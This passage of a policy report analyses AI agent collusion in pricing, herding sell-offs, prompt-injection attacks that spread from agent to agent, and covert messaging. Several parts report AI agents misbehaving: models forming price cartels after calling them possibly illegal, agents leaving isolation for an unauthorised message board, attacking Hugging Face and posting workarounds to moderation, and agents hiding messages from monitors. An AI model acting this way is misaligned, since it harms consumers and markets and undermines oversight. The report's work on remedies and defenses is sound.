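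Tran and Yu tested prompted models in pricing games, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs. Many of the other models followed fixed rules that had little to do with their rivals. For example, most of them changed how far they priced above the competitive level when prices were expressed in a currency unit worth a tenth as much, which should have made no difference.

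Tran and Yu also trained small models against different rivals. Models trained against a seller that copied their last price learned to keep prices high but did not respond to price cuts. Some models trained against a seller that kept undercutting them learned to match its cuts. When paired with copies of themselves, both kinds could earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, but only the models that matched cuts could enforce the high price, and only against fairly large cuts.

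The tiers in the Institutional AI experiment measure outcomes, so they cannot separate these cases either. The difference affects which remedy is needed, because a deployer whose agent misreads the market is often losing money and so has a reason to fix the agent, unlike a member of a profitable cartel.

### Prompts, penalties and training

When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 Mini agents to avoid collusion, prices fell from 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. But GPT-5 Mini became more collusive when Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave it a written prohibition. The games and the instructions differed, and Keppo and colleagues ran each condition only five times, so neither result settles whether prompts work. Keppo and colleagues also note that firms may have no incentive to add such a prompt and that authorities might be unable to verify it.

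*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared prompts with penalties in a pricing game between two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. A set of instructions that encouraged high prices produced an average of 0.57 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Adding a warning about monitoring reduced this to 0.24. Deducting expected damages from the agents' profits reduced it to 0.08, even though the agents were never told the formula. Adding a third seller with random prices close to the old competitive level pushed the agents' prices below the new competitive benchmark.

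Garra ran each condition only seven times, but the order of the results supports the case for changing which behavior is profitable. The damages also grew with the size and duration of the overcharge. In the economic model behind them, damages of this kind lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, while a fixed fine does not change it.

Penalties may work less well once agents have a history of colluding. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested agents that checked each other's work and found that a penalty did not reliably stop established collusion, but erasing the agents' memories did.

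Prompting a model not to collude is also weaker than training it not to, because a deployer could not undo the training by editing the instructions. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes agents on explicit economic and moral preferences and places them in a two-firm pricing game. Training has been tested much less than prompts or penalties.

Differences between models suggest that training could affect collusion, but they don't show that developers have solved the problem. Andon Labs, which tests agents in simulated businesses, reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. Its later post, *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal simulations.

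According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, another model, Claude Opus 5, identified price fixing in one simulation as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. It later made similar proposals anyway, such as splitting up products or setting minimum prices. It also broke 11 truces, so its cartels were not necessarily stable.

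Even if a developer successfully trained an agent against collusion, the effect might not last, because a firm could reverse it by training its own pricing agent to earn more. Tran and Yu's small models similarly learned to keep prices high because their training rewarded it. Authorities would also need a way to test the trained agent. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found with nine models that reading an agent's reasoning was not a sufficient safeguard.

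### Limiting what agents can see

Access controls may reduce collusion more than the clean security audit suggests. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two sellers less data on its rival's past prices, the average price fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also found that an agent's set-up can determine the outcome. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full price history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing only occasionally, moved towards competitive prices when they played one another. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors need to examine these deployment choices as well as the prompt and the model.

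An assessor could check that a pricing agent has no access to competitors' confidential data, just as they would check any other permission. This control is harder to apply to public prices, because a hotel's agent can find a rival's rates on a booking site, where customers also need to see them. Any rule against using those rates would also have to apply to every hotel.

### What competition law covers

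Keppo and colleagues report that in 2025 an official at the US Department of Justice warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". Whether such a cartel would be illegal depends partly on how the agents reached a high price.

The UK's main prohibition on collusion applies only to an agreement or a concerted practice, which is a looser form of coordination between firms. *AI and collusion* (2026), a statement from the UK's competition authority, the CMA, says that algorithms which follow a price leader and punish deviations could produce collusive outcomes without human communication or an explicit agreement. The law firm Linklaters explains in *Agentic AI* that purely parallel conduct is not itself unlawful, and that authorities have always found it difficult to distinguish from illegal price signalling.

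The law does cover firms that use software to carry out an agreement. In 2016 the CMA found that two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and had used pricing software to carry this out. Sharing confidential information through a common pricing tool can also be illegal, even if the firms never contact each other directly. In March 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott had shared sensitive information through a tool run by the data company CoStar, according to TLT's *CMA focus on AI, collusion and competition law*. In the United States, the government's settlement with RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, restricts the use of competitors' non-public data.

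The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, is more cautious about the future. Its July 2026 opinion, *AI agents*, reports that firms and institutions the authority consulted raised the risk of algorithmic collusion. The authority says this risk could materialise in online shopping if agents began to take part in price negotiations. For now, it recommends making full use of existing law and monitoring the sector closely.

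The need to prove an agreement can undermine deterrence. The UK competition authority can fine a firm up to 10% of its annual turnover. In the quantity game, each colluding firm has a turnover of 30 × 70 = 2,100 per round, so the maximum fine is 210 for each round in a year, while the firm gains 100 per round from colluding. To deter a year of collusion through the fine alone, the authority would need a 48% chance of both detecting it and proving a violation. For two years of collusion, it would need about 95%. Purely tacit collusion is lawful, so the chance is zero and no fine is large enough to deter it. Disqualifying directors or prosecuting individuals adds to the deterrent only if somebody has broken the law.

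The CMA can also open a market investigation and remedy problems caused by coordination without establishing whether the firms had reached an understanding. This is the existing power closest to the market rules that advocates want. It could cover tacit collusion between agents, but the CMA would have to show that coordination was harming competition in that market.

A regulator would first have to find the collusion. The CMA screens markets with AI and other tools, and offers rewards of up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels. Rewards work best when someone inside a firm knows about an agreement. If two pricing agents have settled on a high price by themselves, the firms that deployed them may have noticed only that profits are up.

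## Agents that sell at the same moment as a test

Unlike firms in a cartel, which profit from acting alike, agents that all sell shares at the same moment usually lose by it, because each gets a lower price than if the others had waited. Deployers therefore have more reason than cartel members to accept a remedy, and a supervisor does not have to prove an agreement.

### How agents cause a crash without communicating

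A common way for investors to limit their risk is to set a target for volatility, which measures how widely prices swing over a year. Suppose a client's target is 12%. If a turbulent week raises the estimated volatility of the client's shares to 16%, the agent cuts the holding to 12/16, or three quarters, of its normal size. At 24%, it cuts the holding to half.

Selling when estimated volatility rises is sensible for one client. But other agents see the same prices and make much the same calculation, so they sell on the same day. Their sales widen the price swings, which raises the volatility estimate again, and the agents sell more. This happens without any agent contacting another, and each has done what its client asked.

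Suppose every 1% fall makes the agents sell enough to push prices down by another 0.5%. A 4% fall caused by bad news then leads to further falls of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, for a total fall of 8%. In general, if each fall causes another one *κ* times as large, an initial fall of *d* grows to *d*/(1 − *κ*), provided *κ* is below 1. With *κ* = 0.8, the 4% fall would become 20%.

Formulas of this kind contributed to the crash of October 1987. Large US investors had adopted "portfolio insurance", which limited losses by selling more as the market fell. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, puts the shares managed this way at $60–90 billion and notes that a few institutions did much of the selling. On 19 October, US share prices fell by more than a fifth. The formulas were probably not the only cause, but they added sales just when buyers were scarce.

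The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began when one firm's program was selling about $4.1 billion of share-index futures, according to a joint investigation by US regulators. The program sold at a rate tied to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Share indices dropped 5–6% in a few minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. In the futures market, the recovery followed a five-second automatic pause in trading.

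### A simulation of AI wealth advisers

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI agents manage investments for many clients. Each agent forms a view of 20 shares, decides how much of each to hold, checks the client's risk limits and trades. Clients consult their agents more often after large price moves, but the agents check risk limits every day. Half the agents apply a volatility target, and 30% apply a rule that halves a client's exposure to shares after a 15% loss from the peak.

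The underlying price movements come from 8,312 days of real returns on 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. The agents' orders then move prices further. Four times as much unabsorbed selling pushes a price down about twice as far. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market. Five AI providers supply them, and the largest supplies 80.5% of the agents, matching the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026.

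Markets also fall for other reasons, so Kohli isolates the part of each price movement that the agents cause. The main measure, here called tail selling, is the agent-caused fall that only the worst 1% of five-day periods exceed. Tail selling was 0.62% of the index when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%.

These falls are far smaller than the 1987 crash, but they add to whatever else is pushing prices down. Kohli also replayed the market of early 2020, when the 20 shares fell by 39.7%. Agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened that fall by about 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, they raised the lowest point slightly because they had sold early and begun buying again before prices reached it, so the danger is greatest in fast crashes.

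Average volatility is a poor warning sign, since it was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. The speed of the agents' response matters more. Kohli compared them with a traditional automated adviser that held the same views but reviewed each client about once a month, on staggered dates. The agents produced 1.47 to 1.90 times as much tail selling as the adviser.

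### The effective number of decision-makers

Agents that share a few models do not hold independent opinions. Kohli calculates how many independent investors would produce the same swings in average opinion as a very large population of agents:

*N*<sub>eff</sub> = 1/[(1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)]

- *N*<sub>eff</sub> is the effective number of independent decision-makers.
- *h* is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from individual clients and their circumstances. Kohli sets it at 0.4, so the other 60% comes from the models.
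- *ρ* is the share of the models' part that is common to all providers. Kohli uses 0.48, based on an estimate by Ross and colleagues. (It is not the correlation between failures that *ρ* stood for in the booking example.)
- *H* is the chance that two agents picked at random use the same provider. It equals the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.805² + 0.109² + 0.059² + 0.018² + 0.010² ≈ 0.66.

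The expression in square brackets is the average correlation between two agents' views. Any two agents share the part common to all providers, but they share a provider's own part only if they both use that provider. If each view has variance 1, the average of *n* independent views has variance 1/*n*. With a very large number of correlated views, individual differences cancel out and the variance of the average equals the correlation. Setting the two variances equal gives the formula.

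With Kohli's figures, *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H* is 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66 ≈ 0.82. Multiplying by 0.6 gives about 0.49. The effective number is therefore 1/0.49, or about 2.0, which means a million agents would have opinions about as varied as those of two independent investors.

If every agent used a different provider, *H* would be almost zero, but the effective number would still be only 1/(0.6 × 0.48) ≈ 3.5 because models from different providers agree so much. Making the advice more personal would have a larger effect. If *h* rose to 0.8 with the providers unchanged, the effective number would be about 6.1.

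### Diversifying the models or the risk rules

A supervisor might conclude from this formula that the market needs more providers and more personal advice. Kohli tested both, along with three changes to how agents manage risk and trade.

| Change | What it involves | Effect on tail selling |
|---|---|---|
| More providers | Ten providers of equal size | +0.2% |
| More personal advice | *h* rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | +6% |
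| Staged trades | Agents spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Limit on participation | Once agents' trading passes 20% of daily volume, the limit holds it to 10% | −35% |
| Varied risk rules | Agents use different volatility targets, loss thresholds and periods for estimating risk | −52% |
| The last three together | | −63% |

Using ten providers made a difference too small to distinguish from zero, even though it would raise the effective number from 2.0 to about 3.1. The formula describes opinions about shares, which mostly affect which shares agents prefer. An agent that turns against an airline sells its shares and buys another company's. If many agents agree, they can crowd into or out of the same companies, but little money leaves the market as a whole. For the whole market to fall, agents have to reduce their total holdings together, and in the simulation the risk rules are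 a major reason they do.

The best remedy depends on the rule that causes the selling. When every agent used a volatility target, varying the settings cut tail selling by 65%, compared with 19% for staging trades. When every agent used the 15% loss rule, staging cut it by 34%, and varying the settings made no clear difference.

The effects of the three measures overlap. Together they cut tail selling by 63%. If their effects were independent, they would leave 0.76 × 0.65 × 0.48 ≈ 24% of it, a cut of 76%. An advantage of combining them is that the limit on participation rarely has to act. It was active on 14.6% of days on its own, but on only 0.7% when agents also staged their trades and used varied rules.

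The combination had no measurable cost for clients, and staging trades improved their results because slower sales moved prices less. Kohli applied each measure to every agent at once, so the simulation does not show what happens to a platform that sells immediately while its competitors wait. The results therefore do not establish that platforms would adopt the combination without being forced to. A voluntary agreement could break down, as with the random delay for the 1,000 sellers.

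These results support the case for market rules, although none of the three measures is a fee or a fine. An assessor could check that one platform stages its trades or varies its settings. But if every platform chose the same range of settings, clients of different platforms would still sell at the same time, so somebody has to compare platforms and make the measures binding.

More providers helped in another part of the simulation, where some agents received false information for five days, for example from a poisoned data source. The affected agents pushed the index down by 1.05% when they all belonged to the dominant provider, and by 0.19% when they all belonged to one of ten equal providers. Kohli puts the difference at a factor of about 5.7. Concentration among providers is therefore a serious security problem even if it does not cause general selling, and it strengthens the case for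 strict security standards at the largest provider. Having more providers gave no protection when the same false information reached all of them.

### How much one simulation can show

The 63% cut is fairly stable within Kohli's model. Across 14 alternative assumptions, including ones about trading volume and how orders affect prices, the combined measures reduced tail selling by 59% to 70%. But all these tests share the model's basic design, and nobody yet has enough data on real agents' trades to check that design.

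The result for providers may depend on Kohli's choice to give agents the same mix of risk rules whichever provider they use. If one provider's model tended to recommend volatility targets and another's tended to recommend holding shares through a crisis, adding providers would also make the rules more varied, and might reduce tail selling after all.

The simulated agents also follow fixed formulas, while real ones would use language models that can change their plans. The market contains only 20 large US shares, which are easier to sell than many bonds. It has no professional traders who might buy when agents sell too cheaply, or sell ahead of them and make the fall worse. The simulation runs in one-day steps, so it cannot reproduce a crash within a single day, like the one in 2010.

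The feedback measured by *κ* was weak. Even in a harsher version of the model, where every agent had a risk rule and each extra sale moved prices by the same amount, *κ* reached only 0.06, which would make an initial fall about 6% larger. Most of the damage in the model comes from many agents selling at once rather than from the selling that follows. It would be useful to know whether this also holds for agents that react within seconds.

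### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England mostly treats selling by AI agents as a future risk. Its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) states that trading firms use more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work. In October, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of financial firms. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of those answering the full survey had agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

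The current rules apply to financial firms whatever technology they use. In *Agents of change* (2026), Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that these frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Stock exchanges also have general trading halts, such as the US market's pause when its main index has fallen by 7% in a day. The Bank has contributed to the Financial Stability Board's 12 practices for adopting AI, on matters such as management oversight, testing and incidents. These could make each firm safer, but supervisors would not learn from them that a thousand well-run agents were about to sell.

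The Bank is still testing how such selling might arise. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) shows that the committee asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes a letter in which Breeden rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden wrote that tests would focus on herding, in which agents all move the same way.

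The main experiment is Project Logos, which the Bank runs with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. In the project, agents based on language models manage portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden said the researchers want to learn which features of an agent's design could cause herding. The project could fill one of the main gaps in Kohli's work because its agents do not have to follow fixed formulas.

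Market-wide halts designed for AI agents are only under consideration. Breeden said the simulations could explore whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a "market meltdown". They could also examine whether agents' objectives should include public policy goals. The July report includes the broader question of whether regulators have the information and powers to contain agents' collective behavior.

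The Bank of England's warnings continued in September, when its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank said in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics".

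According to Business Quarter, the committee accepts that harm could arise even when each system works as intended. This is the central claim of those who want market rules. So far the committee has called for safeguards that grow as firms give agents more authority, but it has not settled on a particular halt.

### Whether a halt would work

A known threshold can make agents sell sooner. Suppose the index is down 6% and trading will pause at 7%. An agent that plans to sell expects a price 0.5% better if it waits an hour and the market stays open. If the market halts before then, the agent expects 3% less once trading resumes. If the chance of a halt is *q*, waiting is better only if 0.5(1 − *q*) is greater than 3*q*, so *q* must be below one in seven. As the index approaches 7%, *q* rises and more agents decide to sell immediately, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet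 effect.

China may have experienced it in January 2016, after introducing a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. Prices reached both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule. In March 2020, the US market paused at its 7% threshold on four days but never reached the next threshold, at 13%. Neither case shows what would have happened without the halts, but the contrast suggests that setting two thresholds close together is a bad idea.

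The agents in Kohli's simulation do not anticipate the 7% halt, so they could not produce a magnet effect. Real agents could read the rule and plan around it. Keeping triggers secret, as Tomašev and colleagues propose, would make that harder. Another option is to slow selling gradually, as the limit on participation does, so that an agent has less to lose by waiting. Even then, agents that knew when the limit would start might hurry to trade first.

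Agents' speed is less of a problem for an automatic halt than for a person with a kill switch. An exchange's software can stop matching orders however quickly they arrive, and in 2010 a five-second pause was long enough to help. A supervisor who has to identify a faulty model, contact the firms that use it and decide whether to turn it off may need hours. Breeden also considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything agents do.

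A kill switch could also remove buyers. If a supervisor turns off agents that are offering both to buy and to sell, the remaining sellers may have nobody to trade with, and prices could fall further. Such a switch is safest when used on a model that is clearly malfunctioning. In an ordinary sell-off, where every agent is working correctly, pausing the whole market would carry less of this risk.

Neither remedy covers everything that agents can sell or move. When one exchange halts trading, an agent may turn to futures, a foreign market or a private trading platform. It may also move cash, which no stock exchange could stop. If a million customers let agents look after their savings, and every agent reacted to a rumour about one bank by transferring £5,000 out, the bank would lose £5 billion of deposits, possibly within minutes. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*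 (2026) for June record one member of this advisory group suggesting that agents which drive customers' behaviour on a large scale would need stronger controls, including kill switches.

Ordinary access controls are more useful at a bank than in the stock market. All transfers out of a bank pass through its own systems, so the bank can see the total and limit how fast agents move money. Business Quarter notes that some financial institutions already restrict outside agents' access to customer accounts. A bank has its own reasons to limit these transfers, although customers who find they cannot withdraw their savings may panic.

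In the stock market, somebody would first have to add up trades from many platforms. Kohli proposes that platforms combine their totals without revealing individual clients' trades, and add random noise to protect privacy. With 10 million clients, a limit based on these noisy totals worked as well as one based on exact data. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on an extra 23% of days.

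A market-wide halt works without identifying sellers, but a limit on agents alone requires knowing which orders come from agents. If an agent can make its orders look like its owner's, it can avoid the limit, and the measured total of agent trading will be too low. Business Quarter reports that financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Standards for agent identity are meant to provide this information, so the limit on participation, although a market rule, could not work without a security control.

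## Attacks that spread from agent to agent as a test

Security standards should work better against attacks that spread from agent to agent than against collusion or simultaneous selling. Such an attack spreads only if each agent wrongly accepts a malicious instruction or a false record and then passes it on, so a security control that prevents either step stops the attack. Cartels and sell-offs, by contrast, can arise among agents that all work correctly.

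### Spread in experiments

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied ideas and instructions that lead an agent to pass them on. In one set-up, six agents worked on a software project, and one of them started with the planted idea. In the other, agents met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings, which let the researchers follow an idea through as many as ten agents. Some instructions spread at a steady rate along the whole chain. After the first agent, about half of the attempts to pass them on succeeded, so the number of affected agents would grow if each met more than two others.

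Harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. Susceptibility differed greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the instructions in the paired meetings, while GPT-5.4 was roughly as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost totally immune. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread ideas this way, but none was very successful.

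*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested assistants that belonged to different people and never exchanged messages. Users asked their assistants only to read and write files, then shared those files as colleagues share reports. A malicious instruction planted in one file spread through simulated workplaces and social groups. In the larger simulations, it reached 60–80% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, in chains of up to eight steps. Assistants affected early on passed it to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. The main experiments let assistants send files to an outside service, which strict limits on outgoing connections would prevent.

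*AgentWorm* (2026) measured faster spread. With five contacts per agent and a success rate of 40% to 84%, each infected agent infected between 2.0 and 4.2 others on average. Periodic clean-up alone did not end the outbreak, presumably because the attack could reinfect cleaned agents.

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding weaknesses, had discovered instructions that made an agent copy them into its emails and files. Cross (2026) notes in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that the published examples show one agent copying the instructions, not a chain of agents passing them on, and that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulations.

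### Real incidents

In the best-documented real incidents, agents influenced one another on a large scale without any outside attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks and meant to keep them isolated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, mostly about ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack took part in it.

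Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI's agents had also used a largely dormant German wiki as a message board for about two months. Independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to the agents. When moderators began deleting the pages, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. According to the software developer Simon Willison, activity dropped to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI shut the agents down.

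These incidents are weak evidence about attacks that spread between companies, because a single deployer ran all the agents and could stop them, and the agents were sharing their own ideas rather than an attacker's instruction. But the incidents show that agents may act on messages from agents they know nothing about, and that isolation can fail even at a leading developer.

### A simple model of spread

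If each affected agent contacts 8 others and each contact succeeds with probability 0.2, an agent affects 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 more on average. Each of those affects another 1.6, so the attack affects about 110 new agents at the tenth step. Epidemiologists call the 1.6 a reproduction number. An attack tends to grow when this number is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1.

A filter that halves the probability of success reduces the number to 0.8 if every deployer adopts it. If only half do, the average probability is 0.15, the number is 1.2, and the attack still grows. In general,

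*R* = *kp*(1 − *ea*),

where *R* is the reproduction number, *k* is the number of contacts, *p* is the probability that a contact succeeds without the filter, *e* is the share of successful contacts that the filter prevents, and *a* is the share of deployers that use it. Here *R* = 1.6(1 − 0.5*a*), which equals 1 when *a* is 0.75. More than 75% of deployers therefore have to adopt the filter for the attack to die out.

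This filter is too weak against faster attacks, even if everyone adopts it. It would cut the highest figure in *Share-Borne AI Virus* from 2.1 to 1.05, which is still above the threshold. At the 4.2 measured in *AgentWorm*, a filter that everyone uses would have to block more than 76% of the contacts that would otherwise succeed.

Reducing contacts between agents works as well as making them more resistant, because spread depends on the number of contacts multiplied by the chance that each one passes on the attack. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) applies this to a simulated stock market with a forum where every agent reads every post. Even with the most resistant model it compared, a group of more than ten agents would pass the threshold for spread. The forum's operator could reduce contacts without help from deployers, for example by showing each post to fewer agents.

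A model's developer can also lower the probability that an attack succeeds for all its customers at once. OpenAI reports that training with GPT-Red helped GPT-5.6 Sol make six times fewer failures on its hardest benchmark for direct prompt injections, which are malicious instructions given to a model. A sixfold fall in *p* would reduce the example's 1.6 to about 0.27, although a benchmark score does not measure *p* directly. Relying on one developer also carries a risk. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, 12 of the 15 trading systems used the same model family, so an instruction that worked on one agent would probably work on most of the others.

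### What the model leaves out

Real agents differ in how many others they reach, but the model treats them all alike. In the example, only 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 17%, of affected agents would pass the attack to nobody. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, the share was 53%, and the most active 20% caused 69% of transmissions. Many attacks would therefore die out, but one that reached a very active agent could spread quickly. Protecting the most active agents should limit the spread more than protecting the same number at random.

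Unprotected agents may also deal mostly with one another. Suppose 80% of deployers use the filter. *R* is then 0.96, which looks low enough to stop the attack. But if 6 of an unprotected agent's 8 contacts are also unprotected, it affects 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 of them on average, and the attack keeps growing within that group. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) allows for this by counting, for each pair of agent types, how many agents of the second type are affected by one agent of the first.

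Recovery is also missing. If an operator disconnected each affected agent after 4 of its 8 contacts, the reproduction number would fall to 0.8 without any filter. The operator would have to detect affected agents quickly, since an agent may make its contacts within minutes.

The inputs can also vary. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that researchers must estimate the reproduction number for each deployment, because repeated contacts and shared causes can shift the threshold. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026), which is about software faults, adds that a measured probability may no longer hold after agents adapt. The 75% figure is therefore an illustration and would make a poor regulatory target.

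### Why deployers protect themselves too little

Suppose the filter costs a deployer $30 a month and reduces the chance of a successful attack on its agent from 20% to 10%. If an attack costs the deployer $200, the filter saves it $20 on average, so the deployer does not buy it. But if half of deployers are protected, a compromised agent passes the attack on to 1.2 others on average, so the filter would also save other deployers 0.1 × 1.2 × $200 = $24 at the next step alone. The total benefit is therefore at least $44, which is more than the filter's price.

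Economists call this problem interdependent security. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) illustrates it with airlines that can screen their own passengers' bags but not those transferred from another airline. In its two-airline example, screening costs $185. An airline that does not screen has a 20% chance of losing $1,000 to a bomb in its own baggage, and a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline, which would then lose $1,000. The table shows one airline's expected cost.

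| | The other airline screens | The other airline does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| It screens | $185 | $185 + $100 = $285 |
| It does not screen | $200 | $200 + $80 = $280 |

(The $80 is 80% of $100, because Kunreuther and Heal assume that a second bomb does no further damage.)

Screening saves an airline $15 if the other screens, but costs it an extra $5 if the other does not. This gives two equilibria, one in which both screen and one in which neither does. The airlines can remain stuck at a cost of $280 each, although both would prefer $185. Unlike in the database example, where adding clutter was the better choice whatever the others did, each airline here is willing to screen once it is confident that the other will.

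The incentive is weaker in a computer network, because one infected machine can infect all the others. If *n* owners face the same figures and the others are all unprotected, protection is worth $200 × 0.9<sup>*n*−1</sup> to a single owner, or about $77 with 10 machines and $9 with 30.

Kunreuther and Heal assume that protection does nothing against threats from inside the network. This fits a deployer that screens messages from strangers but trusts its business partners' agents. A filter on all incoming messages is more like a vaccine. They describe the opposite pattern for vaccines, where people have less reason to get vaccinated as more others do. Adoption of such filters would then stall once attacks became rare. A limit on what an agent can send mainly protects other people, so its deployer has little reason to accept it.

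The short warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested places almost no burden on deployers, so most should be willing to add it. A strict filter can have a larger drawback because it also blocks useful messages. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that 18.4% of 39,026 posts contained instructions that could prompt another agent to act. A filter that removed all of these posts would probably block many harmless ones.

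### Ways to raise adoption

The remedy for a spreading attack is a security control, but persuading enough deployers to use it is an incentive problem. Kunreuther and Heal compare several solutions to this problem, which are somewhat hard to apply to agents.

| Measure | Effect on the two airlines | Difficulty with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Each pays $185 instead of losing $280 | Somebody has to inspect every deployer, including those abroad |
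| Fine for not screening | Any fine above $5 makes screening the better choice, whatever the other airline does | An authority has to know who lacks the control |
| Liability for harm to others | An airline would pay up to $300 for screening, $200 for itself and $100 for the other | Victims have to trace the attack back through several companies |
| Insurance | A joint insurer can require both to screen and cut each premium by $200 | Insurers need evidence that the control is working |
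| Condition of entry | Each airline refuses transferred bags from one that does not screen | It covers only agents that need the operator's permission |

The fine can be small because screening and not screening have nearly the same expected cost for an airline. Once both airlines screen, neither pays the fine. If screening cost $220, an airline would prefer not to screen even when the other did, and the fine would have to exceed $40.

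Liability is attractive in theory but hard to apply to attacks that spread from agent to agent, because someone has to trace them to their source. Investigators of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing needed many months to establish which bag had carried the bomb and where the bag came from. Similarly, an instruction that has passed through eight assistants may have left traces in the records of eight companies, some of which have reason not to search them. Liability is more promising when a deployer has clearly neglected a basic control, because a court then doesn't need to reconstruct the whole chain.

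The effect of insurance depends on who covers whom. An airline's own insurer would cut its premium by only $180 for screening, less than screening costs, because the other airline could still pass it a bomb. A marketplace that insured all its participants together would take account of the harm they do to one another. Insurance can also make participants careless if the insurer cannot check what they do. Wharton Magazine describes Kunreuther and Heal's preferred approach as a combination of regulation, insurance and third-party inspection.

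Existing mandates mostly require disclosure. Nolan explains that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents within 15 days, or two days for the most severe. No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. Such reports help more with the next attack than with the current one. If each round of spread took an hour, an attack with a reproduction number of 1.6 could in principle reach about 79,000 new agents in the 24th hour.

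Conditions of entry look like the best starting point where a marketplace has an operator. The operator can test agents before admitting them, and a deployer that refuses the control loses customers, so deployers have a reason of their own to protect others. The operator may not have to persuade everyone. Heal and Kunreuther's *Interdependent Security: A General Model* identifies the smallest group whose adoption would lead everyone else to adopt. Suppose protection costs $150 in the ten-machine network. Once seven owners are protected, each of the other three faces only two other unprotected machines. Protection is then worth $200 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> = $162 to each of them, so they buy it too. If only six were protected, it would be worth about $146 to each of the remaining four, and adoption would stop.

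In open environments, where no operator controls entry, mandates on model developers and large businesses are more practical than inspecting every deployer.

### Secret communication between agents

Agents may also pass messages that their overseers are not meant to notice. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) studies agents that hide information in ordinary-looking text (steganography). The models of the time had limited ability to do this, though GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors. Detecting such messages remains an open problem. In *The Science of Agent Networks*, the Cooperative AI Foundation sets out research it wants to fund, including tests of whether groups of agents develop covert channels.

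Suppose two hotels' pricing agents hide hints about next week's rates in routine messages about shared airport transfers. A security engineer would have to treat both agents as adversaries trying to evade a monitor, even though nobody has hacked either of them. An economist would point out that both hotels profit, so neither has a reason to close the channel. So the marketplace or a competition authority has to monitor the messages, and it needs sanctions to make the channel unprofitable.

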